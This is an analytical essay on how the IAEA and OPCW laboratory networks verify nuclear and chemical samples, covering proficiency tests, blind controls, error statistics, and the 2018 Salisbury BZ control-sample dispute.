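Balsley and colleagues counted 25 laboratories in 2024, in twelve member states and the European Commission. The IAEA's 2025 report to its General Conference lists 26, in Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission. A laboratory can qualify in five areas: environmental samples, nuclear material, the characterisation of materials, heavy water (which some reactors use), and reference materials with other quality control.

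The 2025 report does not break down the network's members by task. The best available guide to how many analyse environmental samples is the 16 outside laboratories that did so in 2021, and the agency is still looking for more that can do bulk or uranium particle analysis. Fewer laboratories supply reference particles. Savannah River says it is one of only three programmes in the world that the IAEA has qualified to make them, and the other two must be Jülich and Pacific Northwest. Savannah River and Pacific Northwest are both American, have the same government sponsor and worked together on the method. If Washington cut their funding, Jülich might be the only supplier left.

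All five nuclear powers recognised by the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons have laboratories in the network: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. The four other nuclear-armed states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, do not. The network has no members in Africa, the Middle East, South Asia or Southeast Asia, and Brazil is its only member in Latin America. Iran has no laboratory in the network, although the IAEA's safeguards department has a separate office for verification in Iran.

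Expertise explains much of this. A state that has built reactors, fuel plants or bombs has trained people to measure uranium and plutonium, and has usually paid for the instruments. But the result is politically awkward. Savannah River counts seven American members, six of them Department of Energy laboratories and one belonging to the armed forces. The other four recognised nuclear powers have at least one each, so the five states host at least 11 of the 26 members. The treaty makes the IAEA responsible for checking that states without nuclear weapons do not divert material to make them. Nuclear-armed states therefore provide much of the capacity for examining dust from those states, which is unlikely to reassure a government that already considers the treaty unfair.

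Because the network includes laboratories from rival countries, the IAEA can send one cloth to an American laboratory and a matching cloth to a Russian or Chinese one. If both find the same unexpected enrichment, it is hard to argue that either government invented it. No public list shows how often the agency pairs laboratories this way, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular finding had such support.

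### What the IAEA controls and what it must trust

Most members described here are national laboratories that depend on their own governments for funding. The German environment ministry funded Jülich's work on highly enriched particles. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US Energy Department agency that also maintains the country's nuclear warheads, funded the particle programmes at Savannah River and Pacific Northwest. The State Department supported Savannah River's work with the IAEA. Oak Ridge analyses the IAEA's swipes in bulk through a State Department programme, according to Newswise's *At ORNL, 18 nuclear analytical chemistry methods get international stamp of approval*.

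None of this is evidence that a government has altered a measurement, but the arrangement does give a government other ways to influence the work. It can cut a laboratory's budget or give national work priority over the IAEA's samples. It may also see the results, which in the American case go to the national network. A university is somewhat more independent of its government, but it still needs funding for expensive equipment.

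The IAEA sets the specifications for reference particles, decides which laboratories qualify, codes the samples, chooses where to send them and compares the results. It also runs regular exercises that compare measurements across the main techniques and include laboratories outside the network. But once a cloth has left Seibersdorf, the agency has to trust people it does not employ to report what they measured and not to share it with anyone who has no right to see it.

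Accreditation gives some assurance about the quality of a laboratory's work. Oak Ridge and Savannah River are accredited for some of their methods under ISO 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories that covers management, staff training, the traceability of measurements and the handling of documents. These requirements help prevent careless work, but a laboratory could meet all of them and still be under pressure from its ministry.

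It is unclear whether a member laboratory can lose its qualification. The IAEA's 2025 report describes a "rigorous quality control programme" but gives no rule for suspending or removing a laboratory and names none that has failed. The network has grown from 24 laboratories in 2023 to 26, but a laboratory may have left and been replaced. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is much more open about this. Its notice, OPCW (2026), lists 29 laboratories in 24 states that may analyse its environmental samples, marks four of them as temporarily suspended and includes their performance ratings.

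The IAEA could achieve much the same result quietly by sending a weak laboratory no more samples. A public suspension would embarrass the government that nominated and funded the laboratory, and the agency may need that government's help to find a replacement. In a letter thanking the University of Western Australia, the IAEA wrote that it would struggle to draw its conclusions in time without such institutions. The agency has a backlog of samples, and qualifying a successor can take up to five years, so it would have to think hard before dropping even a mediocre laboratory.

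## Testing laboratories with samples whose answers are known

A laboratory that qualified ten years ago may since have lost its best analyst or worn out its instrument. Comparing its results with a second laboratory's is a poor way to check its work, because sister cloths can carry different grains and nobody knows the true composition of either. The IAEA therefore needs samples of known composition, which it can use openly or in secret.

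In a proficiency test, an organiser announces the exercise, sends every participant a similar sample and scores the results against a value it has withheld. A blind control sample arrives among real swipes under a similar code number, so the laboratory does not know it is being tested. The blind control therefore measures what the laboratory does in routine work, which matters more to a state facing an accusation than what the laboratory can do when it knows it will be scored. However, nearly all the public evidence comes from announced tests.

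### The European tests on uranium particles

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Geel, which certified the uranium for Jülich's particles, also runs the Nuclear Signatures Interlaboratory Measurement Evaluation Programme (NUSIMEP), which began in 1996. Its early rounds used dry uranium nitrate or liquids, including simulated urine. NUSIMEP-6, in 2008, was the first to use single particles.

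Each participant in NUSIMEP-6 received a graphite disc with uranium grains of nearly natural composition. Participants had to measure the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by their routine methods, and could choose to measure the much rarer minor isotopes, uranium-234 and uranium-236. Fifteen institutes reported results, seven of them members of the IAEA's network. In their report of January 2009, *NUSIMEP-6*, the organisers concluded that laboratories could measure uranium-235 and uranium-234 but had difficulty with uranium-236. In an article published under the same title that November, *NUSIMEP-6* (2009), they concluded that laboratories had difficulty with uranium-234 as well.

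The organisers made NUSIMEP-7 harder in 2011. Each participant received two discs. One held grains of a single composition, enriched to 0.9 per cent, slightly above natural uranium. The other held a mixture of those grains and grains enriched to 3.3 per cent, which is typical of reactor fuel. Participants had to work out which disc was which, measure ten grains of each composition and report the averages. The organisers made the grains by letting certified uranium hexafluoride react with moist air, much as it does when it leaks in a plant.

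*NUSIMEP-7* (Truyens, Stefaniak and colleagues, 2011) reports that 17 of the 24 registered participants submitted results. These 17 came from 14 institutes, because an institute that used two methods registered twice. Seven of the institutes were again network members. Nine participants used ion probes, four vaporised the grains with a laser and fed the vapour into a mass spectrometer, and three heated the grains on a metal filament. One counted alpha radiation, which was unlikely to work well because uranium decays so slowly that a tiny grain emits hardly any.

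### Two scores for one result

The organisers gave each result two scores, which they took from the international standard for such comparisons:

z = (reported value − reference value) ÷ allowed spread

zeta = (reported value − reference value) ÷ √(laboratory's uncertainty² + reference uncertainty²)

The organiser sets the allowed spread in advance, based on what the measurements are for. Zeta uses standard uncertainties, which are roughly the size of the error each party expects in its own value. Ignoring the sign, a score of up to 2 is satisfactory, between 2 and 3 is questionable, and above 3 is unsatisfactory.

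Suppose the reference ratio is 0.03350 ± 0.00005 and a laboratory reports 0.0340 ± 0.0002, both with standard uncertainties. Dividing the difference of 0.0005 by an allowed spread of 1 per cent, or 0.000335, gives a z score of about 1.5. Dividing it by the combined uncertainty, √(0.0002² + 0.00005²) or about 0.000206, gives a zeta score of about 2.4. The result is close enough for its purpose, but the laboratory seems to have understated its uncertainty.

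If the laboratory had claimed ±0.0001 for the same measurement, zeta would have been 4.5, and if it had claimed ±0.001, zeta would have been 0.5. In both cases z would still be 1.5, because it doesn't depend on the uncertainty the laboratory claims. The z score measures how far a result is from the true value, and zeta measures how large that error is given the claimed uncertainty. A laboratory can always improve its zeta by claiming a huge uncertainty, but then its measurement is of little use to an inspector, so the organiser needs z as well.

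The score depends heavily on the spread the organiser allows. If it allows 0.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, z in the example doubles to 3.0, on the border of unsatisfactory. The organisers of NUSIMEP-7 allowed 0.5 per cent for the uranium-235 ratio because they had agreed with the IAEA that network laboratories should measure it to within 1 per cent, counting two standard uncertainties.

Two laboratories, which Truyens and colleagues identify only by number, show how far z and zeta scores can diverge. On the disc with a single composition, laboratory 7098 was 0.5 per cent below the reference value for uranium-235. This gave it a good z of 1.03, but its zeta was 7.27 because it had claimed a standard uncertainty of less than 0.1 per cent. Laboratory 7084 was 2.7 per cent off and had a z of 5.35, but its zeta was only 0.90 because it had given its uncertainty as about 3 per cent.

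If the grains had come from a plant that had correctly declared its uranium, 7098's result would have differed from the declaration by many times more than measurement error could explain. An analyst who took it at face value might have asked the operator about a second batch of uranium. 7084's result wouldn't have prompted that question, but it also wouldn't have revealed a real second batch at 0.92 per cent.

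This kind of overconfidence comes from how laboratories estimate their uncertainties. About two thirds of the participants said they followed the international guides. Some of the others used only the scatter of repeated measurements, which misses any error that is the same each time. Truyens and colleagues found large differences in the claimed uncertainties even between laboratories using the same technique.

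### How well the laboratories did

On the NUSIMEP-7 disc with a single composition, fewer than half the participants had a satisfactory z-score for uranium-235, against about three quarters for uranium-236. This apparent reversal of the earlier pattern arose because the allowed spread was narrower for uranium-235. The last column below gives the median error, calculated from the individual results that Truyens and colleagues list.

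| Ratio to uranium-238 | Allowed spread | Satisfactory z | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 0.5% | 8 of 17 | 1.2% |
| Uranium-234 | 2.5% | 8 of 12 | 2.2% |
| Uranium-236 | 50% | 8 of 11 | 37% |

Laboratories were still far better at measuring uranium-235 than uranium-236. Under the 1 per cent allowance of NUSIMEP-6, 11 of the 17 would have passed on uranium-235. The organisers allowed uranium-236 results to be wrong by a factor of two.

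Such generosity is reasonable because the grains are so small. One participant measured an average diameter of about 0.33 micrometres, so a grain contains roughly 300 million uranium atoms, of which about 2,600 would be uranium-236. An instrument that registers one atom in a hundred would count 26 of them. The expected scatter of a count is about its square root, so the uncertainty for one grain is around 20 per cent, before any other source of error. The same grain would give about 30,000 counts of uranium-235, with an uncertainty of 0.6 per cent. Averaging ten grains reduces both uncertainties by a factor of about three. More laboratories measured uranium-236 in NUSIMEP-7 than in NUSIMEP-6, partly because the NUSIMEP-7 grains contained more of it.

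It is hard to say whether network members did better than the others, because Truyens and colleagues mark the members in their charts but give no separate pass rate for them. Only five of the 17 participants had satisfactory uranium-235 results on both scores for the single-composition disc, so at least two of the seven members must have fallen short on at least one score. For the 3.3 per cent grains, only three participants passed on both, so at least four members did not. Membership therefore did not guarantee satisfactory results, although the standard was strict and some of the shortfalls may have been slight.

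Truyens and colleagues single out the three laboratories with large ion probes for excellent performance. The praise is fair for accuracy, since all three were within 0.7 per cent of the reference value for the uranium-235 ratio every time. But one of them, laboratory 7098, underestimated its own error, with zeta scores of 7.27, 6.72 and 12.04 for that ratio.

Some mistakes were much larger. Laboratory 7109 reported a ratio of 0.214 for the grains whose true ratio was 0.034, with a claimed uncertainty of a fraction of a per cent. The reported ratio corresponds to uranium enriched to nearly 18 per cent, but the grains were ordinary reactor fuel and the plant had declared 3.3 per cent. It may have been a typing error, since another participant asked the organisers for a spreadsheet to prevent such errors, but in a real inspection it could still have cast false suspicion on the inspected state.

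Two other laboratories each reported the same ratio for both kinds of grain on the mixed disc. The one that used a laser gave 0.0286, and the one that counted alpha radiation gave 0.021. The true ratios were 0.009 and 0.034, so both laboratories had presumably measured blends. The discs were crowded, with 150,000 grains or more by one participant's estimate, so a laser could easily hit several at once. Truyens and colleagues conclude that the round confirmed the ability of laboratories to distinguish groups of particles, which holds for most participants but not all.

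When the organisers checked whether all the discs were alike, their uranium-235 measurements varied by 0.64 per cent, but their rule allowed only 0.15 per cent. They attributed this to the precision of the instrument used for the check and accepted the discs because every batch averaged within 1 per cent of the certified value. Their explanation is probably right, because all the grains of one kind came from the same gas. But it also means that their check on the finished discs was less precise than the test they were setting, and that the reference values depended on the certificate for the gas.

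One participant found "alien particles" on both discs, grains that matched neither certified composition. The organisers remeasured discs from the same production batches, found no such grains and concluded that the contamination had happened in the participant's laboratory. The certificate and spare discs supported this conclusion. Analysts of a real swipe have no certificate, and the sister cloths they can compare it with are not identical.

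### The later rounds

NUSIMEP-8 tested bulk analysis. The organisers dissolved fuel containing both uranium and plutonium, added natural uranium and diluted the solution until it held about 10 billionths of a gram of uranium per gram. Jakopič, Buják and colleagues (2014), in *NUSIMEP-8*, report that the results from 19 participants, ten of them network members, were satisfactory overall and in line with the IAEA's quality goals. But the sample reached the laboratories as a liquid, so the round could not detect mistakes in breaking down a cloth, the stage at which a bulk laboratory might lose material or introduce some of its own.

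For NUSIMEP-9, the organisers used particles of about one micrometre from Jülich. Thirty laboratories registered, according to *Certification of a Uranium Micro-particle Reference Material* (Richter, Venchiarutti and colleagues, 2019). Each received a disc with some thousands of particles of one composition, far fewer than in NUSIMEP-7, and had to measure ten of them. Measuring all three ratios was now compulsory, and participants could also estimate how much uranium a particle contained. Each participant paid 600 euros, and the organisers promised not to reveal which results belonged to whom, according to the Joint Research Centre's *NUSIMEP-9* (2018).

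| Round | Sample | Who took part | Network members |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUSIMEP-6 (2008) | One disc, one composition | 15 institutes reported | 7 |
| NUSIMEP-7 (2011) | Two discs, one with two compositions | 14 institutes reported | 7 |
| NUSIMEP-8 (2012–2013) | Uranium and plutonium in solution | 19 participants reported | 10 |
| NUSIMEP-9 (2018–2019) | One disc, one composition | 30 laboratories registered | Not stated |

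Anonymity encourages weak laboratories to take part, but it also lets laboratories publicise good results and keep quiet about bad ones. The US Naval Research Laboratory, which is not a network member, announced that it had correctly identified all the unknown compositions in NUSIMEP-9, according to Defence Industries' *Novel NRL instrument enhances ability to measure nuclear materials*. There is no reason to doubt this, but such announcements do not show how the other participants performed.

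The IAEA identifies laboratories by code in its own comparisons. In 2011 and 2012, six laboratories, coded as Lab 1 to Lab 6, measured traces of 69 other elements in two uranium powders. Each received five portions of each powder and analysed every portion three times. The participants then met to discuss the pooled results. Exercises like this are partly training, and a laboratory that does badly can find out why without public embarrassment.

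### What an announced test cannot measure

NUSIMEP-7 was meant to reflect routine work, but only 11 of the 17 participants said they had followed their routine procedure for such samples. The organisers also extended the deadline by almost ten weeks for everybody, and by a further two weeks for laboratories with technical problems or no access to a nuclear reactor, which one of the methods requires. Seven registered participants never reported results. A laboratory can withdraw from an announced test if its measurements look wrong, but it can't do this with a blind control because it doesn't know which sample that is.

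The samples also differed from swipes. The grains sat on a clean disc, in large numbers and with no dust, so nobody had to search for them. The crowding made the test harder in some ways, because crowded grains are difficult to measure one at a time. Several participants asked for fewer grains in future, and one asked for cotton cloths and more interfering material. A technical meeting at the IAEA in October 2011 recommended adding environmental dust and a small number of grains of a third composition. Adding those grains would have made the exercise much more like an inspector's real task of finding a few odd grains among many ordinary ones.

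Medical laboratories have provided more direct evidence that people behave differently when they know they are being tested. In the 1980s, researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control had methadone clinics send prepared urine samples to 13 drug-testing laboratories as if they came from patients. For barbiturates, the laboratories' error rates on samples that contained the drug ranged from 11 to 94 per cent. The researchers concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests. These were high-volume laboratories doing cheap work, so the difference in care is probably smaller, though unlikely to be zero, among specialists who analyse about one swipe a week.

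The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence for the city's police, has hidden made-up cases among its real ones since 2015, in addition to the announced tests it needs for accreditation. Its quality staff prepare the evidence and submit it like any other case. By 2018, they had submitted 973 hidden samples. Analysts had completed 901 and recognised 51 of those as tests, about 6 per cent. In one group of 144 hidden fingerprint cases, examiners made no false identifications but did make other kinds of error.

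Houston's figures show that a busy laboratory can hide tests successfully, which sceptics had doubted. They don't prove that hidden tests reveal more errors than announced ones, because the two kinds used different material. Hidden tests also check things that a proficiency test skips, such as whether staff log evidence correctly, store it properly and put the right result in the right report. For a swipe, they would cover the handling before measurement, when stray grains are most likely to contaminate it.

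### The IAEA's hidden controls

The agency says that it hides control samples among the coded swipes, but it does not publish how many it sends out, what is on them, how often each laboratory gets them right or what happens after a failure. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a laboratory that knew what the controls looked like could watch for them. Publishing last year's total number of controls and errors seems less likely to help a laboratory do that. The agency may be more worried about how the governments that nominated the laboratories would react, although the OPCW publishes performance ratings for its own designated laboratories, which suggests that publication is workable.

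Making a convincing control is difficult for particle analysis. Jülich's particles are so uniform that a cloth carrying nothing else would look suspicious. Analysts can also look up the composition of the NUSIMEP-9 particles in Truyens, Dürr and colleagues (2020), *Preparation and Certification of the Uranium Oxide Micro Particles IRMM-2329P*. A good control would need ordinary dust, background uranium of several compositions and perhaps a few certified grains. But an honest laboratory might miss so few grains, so the IAEA could not treat a miss as an error. Bulk controls are easier, because technicians can drip a known amount of a certified solution onto a cloth. The simplest control is a clean cloth, which would show whether a laboratory contaminates samples with its own uranium.

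### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a laboratory has analysed *n* blind controls without a mistake. It may still make mistakes, and the record only limits how often. If it goes wrong on a proportion *p* of samples, and each mistake is independent of the others, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual approach is to ask how large *p* could be before a clean record would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. At that limit,

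(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a laboratory gets all of n clean controls right, the 95 per cent upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n, a formula statisticians call the rule of three. For 60 clean controls the limit is 5 per cent (the exact figure is 4.9), so a laboratory with 60 correct results in a row could still be getting about one sample in twenty wrong.

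| Blind controls, no errors | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

One mistake in 60 controls raises the upper limit on the error rate from 4.9 to about 7.7 per cent. The same rule applied to Houston's 144 fingerprint cases gives an upper limit on false identifications of around 2 per cent of cases.

An outside laboratory would need ten years to analyse 60 controls, assuming it does roughly 60 environmental analyses a year and one in ten is a control. By then its staff and instrument might have changed. Getting down to 1 per cent would take 50 years. Each control also takes time that the laboratory could have spent on the backlog of real swipes.

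Pooling the results is of limited help because an average can hide one bad laboratory. Sixteen laboratories with six controls each would provide 96 a year, and a year without errors would put the average error rate below about 3 per cent. But if one laboratory got 30 per cent of its samples wrong and the others made no errors, the average would be about 2 per cent, which is within that limit, and the bad laboratory would have a 12 per cent chance of passing all six of its controls. A state would therefore learn little from the average about the laboratory that accused it.

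Each type of error also needs its own controls. Clean cloths test only for false alarms, while cloths with highly enriched grains mostly test for misses. If the 60 controls are split evenly between the two, the limit for each type of error is nearly 10 per cent. The formula also assumes that the laboratory treats controls like real samples. If the laboratory recognises some controls and takes special care with them, its true error rate on real swipes may be above the limit.

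When violations are rare, a 5 per cent false alarm rate can produce more false findings than real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that three of the 600 swipes in a year carry undeclared material. A 5 per cent rate would produce about 30 false findings, ten times the number of real ones, and even a 1 per cent rate would produce six. If every sample also went to a second laboratory with the same 5 per cent rate, both laboratories would be expected to raise a false alarm on the same sample 1.5 times a year, but only if their mistakes were unrelated. Control samples can't show that the mistakes are unrelated if their known values come from the same certificate as the laboratories' reference particles.

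## Split samples in the Salisbury poisoning dispute of 2018

In April 2018, Russia's foreign minister used a control sample to attack the findings of the laboratory network of the OPCW, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Much like the IAEA, the OPCW sends samples to more than one national laboratory, hides the laboratories' identities from governments and adds controls of known composition.

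### Grades that anyone can read

To join the OPCW's network of designated laboratories, a laboratory needs ISO 17025 accreditation, or an equivalent, for analysing chemical warfare agents, according to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). It must also have taken part in at least three of the last five proficiency tests and passed its last three. Once designated, it normally has to take at least one test a year. The tests also cover sample handling, chain of custody and the written report, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*.

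Participants must identify any chemicals relevant to the treaty in each sample. The OPCW gives each performance a letter grade. A laboratory needs three A's, or two A's and a B, over three tests to succeed, so a single C means failure. The OPCW may then suspend the laboratory temporarily or withdraw its designation. In both cases it stops sending the laboratory real samples, although the laboratory may still do other work for it.

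In March 2019, a year after the Salisbury poisoning, the OPCW's network had 22 laboratories in 18 states, and four of the laboratories were suspended (OPCW, 2019). By March 2026 it had 29 laboratories, again with four suspended. The number of laboratories that scored below the pass mark on their latest three grades is also four.

| Laboratory | Latest three grades, oldest first |
|---|---|
| Spiez (Switzerland) | A, A, A |
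| Porton Down (United Kingdom) | B, A, A |
| Two Russian laboratories | A, A, A each |
| Iran's defence laboratory | A, A, A |
| Polish army laboratory | A, A, C |
| Indian Institute of Chemical Technology | C, C, B |
| Japanese army chemical school | C, C, B |
| Romanian defence laboratory | D, C, B |

The OPCW's laboratory network is politically broader than the IAEA's. Iran, India and Pakistan all have designated laboratories, and Russia has as many as the United States. Many of the laboratories are military institutes, so the network's claim to neutrality rests on its mix of governments, not on independence from them.

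The OPCW separately designates laboratories that analyse biomedical samples such as blood, using a different set of tests. For the 2026 round, the OPCW (2025) arranged for Porton Down to help prepare the samples and for a Chinese military laboratory to help evaluate the results. This division of labour makes it hard for either government to favour a participant without the other noticing.

### From Salisbury to four laboratories

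On 4 March 2018, a toxic chemical put Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in hospital in Salisbury, England. Nicholas Bailey, a police officer, also fell ill. Britain's laboratory at Porton Down identified a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents Soviet chemists reportedly developed, and the British government accused Russia. Moscow denied involvement. On 14 March, Britain asked the OPCW to identify the chemical from samples the OPCW's own experts would collect.

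According to the OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at Its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018), an advance team arrived on 19 March and the full team on 21 March. The experts took environmental samples at the places where the Skripals had reportedly come into contact with the chemical, and blood from all three patients. On 23 March they brought the sealed samples to the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands. Staff there split each sample in front of a British expert and gave Britain one part. The environmental samples then went to two designated laboratories and the biomedical samples to two others. The OPCW did not tell governments which laboratories it had chosen.

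Two laboratories therefore tested each kind of evidence. One pair could show that the chemical was present in Salisbury, and the other that it had entered the victims' bodies. Splitting samples is also more reliable here than in the nuclear case, at least for blood, because two parts of a well-mixed tube are nearly identical, unlike sister cloths.

On 12 April the OPCW published its *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018). The laboratories had found a toxic chemical in the environmental samples and evidence of exposure to the same chemical in all three patients. These results confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The team had requested parts of the samples that British authorities had collected, so that it could check the British analysis. The OPCW gave the chemical's name and structure only in a classified report, which it made available to all member states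 at Britain's request.

Agreement on the name of a chemical is stronger evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no question, because there are so many ways to get a name wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory misidentifies 5 per cent of its samples and that its mistakes spread evenly over 100 other chemicals. The chance that two laboratories both give the same wrong name is

0.05 × 0.05 × 1/100 = 0.000025

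or one in 40,000. But this assumes that the laboratories err independently, and by late March every analyst who read a newspaper knew which answer Britain expected. Two careless laboratories could have made the same convenient guess.

### The BZ claim

Two days after the summary came out, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in a speech that Moscow had received confidential information from the Spiez laboratory in Switzerland. RFE/RL reported that he cited a document dated 27 March. According to Lavrov, the Swiss had found BZ and its precursors, the chemicals used to make it. BZ is an incapacitating agent that disorients people for up to four days. Lavrov said that the United States, Britain and other NATO countries had held it in their arsenals, and that the Soviet Union and Russia had never developed it.

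He did not deny that the laboratory had also found a Novichok agent, A-234. Tsoy reported for The Insider that he argued the concentration would inevitably have killed the victims and called the substance's purity very suspicious. TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts' conclusions on Salisbury case omitted* reports that he also thought the symptoms fitted BZ better and asked the OPCW why its report had left out the Swiss results.

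Some of these claims were wrong. The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact*, an analysis on a blog about chemical weapons, points out that BZ is not a nerve agent, although Lavrov called it one, and that the Soviet Union had its own variant, Substance 78. The argument about concentration is also weak, because neither the purity of a chemical nor its concentration on a surface shows how much of it a person absorbed. Anyone who holds the BZ theory also has to explain why two other laboratories found evidence of the nerve agent in the patients' blood.

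The date is also odd. On 4 April the OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, told member states that he expected the results early the following week. A Swiss report dated 27 March would have been finished about two weeks before then, and within four days of the samples reaching the Netherlands. It could have been an interim report, so the date doesn't prove that the document was false.

Üzümcü answered on 18 April before the Executive Council, a closed-door body of governments. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) includes his closing remarks. He said that a BZ precursor, commonly known as 3Q, had been in a control sample that the OPCW's laboratory prepared under its usual quality-control procedures, and that it had nothing to do with the Salisbury samples. He added that two designated laboratories had reported the 3Q to the OPCW, that the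 report reflected this, and that the laboratories had identified no other chemical. He did not say that the control contained BZ itself.

If that is right, the control worked as intended. A laboratory that reported what the newspapers expected would have missed the 3Q or called it a Novichok. Both laboratories named a chemical that nobody had mentioned in connection with Salisbury, which is good evidence that they were reporting what they had measured. A control containing a Novichok would have been a better test of their ability to recognise that agent, but a poorer test of their honesty.

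Lavrov was able to make his claim because the control sample had worked. A laboratory writes up a control like any other sample, so a genuine report will record a chemical that was never at the scene. Anyone who obtains the report can omit that the sample was a control and present the chemical as a suppressed finding.

Some news coverage reported the answer inaccurately. The Moscow Times' *Russia Dismisses Chemical Watchdog's Spy Poisoning Probe as 'Strange'* (2018) reported that the control sample contained the nerve agent Lavrov had named, but it contained a precursor of BZ, and BZ isn't a nerve agent. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported the answer correctly. So did the Russian state news agency, TASS, which reported on the same day that the OPCW had not detected BZ in the Salisbury samples, though it credited the explanation to Marc-Michael Blum, the head of the OPCW's laboratory.

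Russian officials drew the opposite conclusion from the same answer. In Interfax's *Russia to keep working with OPCW to clarify presence of BZ agent*, an official named Kholstov says the delegation "did not accept" the answer. According to him, Üzümcü and Blum confirmed that BZ was present in the samples and explained that the OPCW needed it to certify the laboratories. This account misdescribes a control as a sample and 3Q as BZ, but a reader who had never heard of blind controls would have trouble seeing the errors.

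### Who could correct the record

Spiez could not publicly discuss its own results. Its spokesman, Andreas Bucher, told Russian media that its contract with the OPCW bound it to confidentiality: "We cannot say or confirm or deny anything." The laboratory said on Twitter that only the OPCW could comment on Lavrov's assertion, but that it had no doubt Porton Down had identified a Novichok.

Four days later Nadine Olivieri Lozano, Switzerland's deputy representative, told the council that a report from Spiez would not have contained the sort of language that Russia was quoting. She did not say whether the laboratory had taken part. *Statement by Nadine Olivieri Lozano* (Olivieri Lozano, 2018) also defends the confidentiality agreements as a guarantee of impartial analysis. Her denial concerned only the wording. The OPCW confirmed that two laboratories had reported 3Q, and she didn't rule out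 that Spiez was one of them.

The OPCW's own policy also limited its response. At the same meeting, Üzümcü restated that the organisation did not reply in public to governments' statements, even critical ones. He replied at council meetings instead, so Lavrov's claim circulated for four days before the OPCW, which knew what was in the control, explained it.

Keeping the laboratories' identities secret prevents governments from putting pressure on them. In this case the secrecy had already weakened before Lavrov named the laboratory. The Trench notes that on 27 March the Swiss foreign ministry had said it was awaiting the results of ongoing investigations, which nearly identified Spiez. Once Lavrov had named the laboratory, its silence protected very little. If laboratories could deny false claims, people would take their silence as confirmation of true ones. It would be safer for the organisation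 itself to reply quickly, according to a rule it had set in advance.

Even a quick reply would have depended on trust, because the OPCW's laboratory had prepared the control and the only evidence that 3Q belonged there came from the organisation under attack. The dispute over the report was also hard to settle from outside. Lavrov said that it left out the Swiss results and Üzümcü said that it reflected them, but the report was classified, so only member states, including Russia, could check. If Üzümcü was right, Russia may have been able to read about the 3Q in the report before Lavrov spoke, so the information need not have leaked from Switzerland.

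The OPCW could have reduced this dependence by lodging a sealed description of the control with several governments before the laboratories began work. Opening it on 18 April would have shown that the 3Q had been added deliberately, and a rival government could have confirmed when the description was lodged. The OPCW's published statements on Salisbury do not mention such a step. Each dispute would reveal one control, so the OPCW's laboratory would have to change the chemicals regularly.

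### Russia's demand for access

The BZ claim was the most striking part of Russia's case but not the most serious. Russia's ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, did not mention it in his long statement to the council on 18 April. *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin* (Shulgin, 2018) lists what he called eight British lies. He said that Russia had repeatedly offered to investigate jointly and that Britain had refused. He also accused Britain of inventing a procedure, arguing that the treaty nowhere provides for the OPCW to verify one state's findings.

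His main objection was that any specialist needs to see the chemical and spectral data before drawing final conclusions, and that the OPCW had given these data only to Britain. Russia would accept no conclusions until its experts had access to the victims, the data and everything Britain knew about the incident.

The OPCW's account differs in that Üzümcü said the organisation does not share the laboratories' full reports with any member state, because the reports could identify the laboratories, and he made no exception for Britain. But Shulgin was right that the two governments were in unequal positions. Britain had one part of every sample and could repeat the whole analysis, while Russia had a classified report that it could not test.

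The OPCW gives part of each sample to the country it visits, which is a sensible protection when that country is under suspicion. In Salisbury, however, that country was Britain, the accuser. No part had been arranged for Russia, and Britain had an understandable reason not to hand evidence to its prime suspect. A neutral third country could have held a spare part for later testing, but Shulgin didn't ask for that, and his demand for access to everything Britain knew suggests it would not have satisfied Moscow.

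Giving Russia a sample would also have carried a risk. If a Russian laboratory had reported a different result, outsiders would have had another contradiction and no way to know whether the laboratory had handled its sample honestly. The OPCW could have tested this only by sending controls to the laboratory as well.

### The same chemical, but whose?

Shulgin also said that the OPCW's report did not contain the word "Novichok" and did not confirm that the chemical came from Russia. The first point is mostly about vocabulary, since a chemist needs the name and structure rather than the nickname, and Lavrov had named A-234 himself. The second point is fair, since in its public summary the OPCW confirmed the chemical's identity and noted its high purity but did not say who had produced it. The Jordan Times nevertheless reported that the OPCW had confirmed that the nerve agent originally came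 from Russia.

Even perfect agreement among four laboratories would not have shown who made the agent, because any competent producer would end up with the same molecule. Shulgin used that argument when he said that several countries, including Britain, had worked on such agents. Chemists trace a batch by its impurities, which depend on the recipe and ingredients used, but the Salisbury samples had almost none.

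A second poisoning provided better material. On 30 June 2018, Charles Rowley and Dawn Sturgess fell ill in nearby Amesbury, and Sturgess later died. The police seized a small bottle from Rowley's house. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (September 2018) on the Amesbury case reports that the bottle held the same chemical as in Salisbury at a concentration of 97 to 98 per cent, and that the laboratories identified a number of impurities in the rest. The OPCW still could not tell whether the chemical in the two cases came from the same batch, because it did not know how the bottle had been stored, and weather and moisture had affected the Salisbury samples.

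So the laboratories could not link the two poisonings to one batch, let alone to a producer. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* reported that an independent inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Russia was responsible for Sturgess's death. According to the statement, Russian intelligence agents used Novichok on the Skripals and then threw away the perfume bottle that held it. The inquiry's conclusion required evidence about people's movements and orders, which the OPCW had never asked its laboratories to provide.

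## The Pangu and Qwen dispute of 2025

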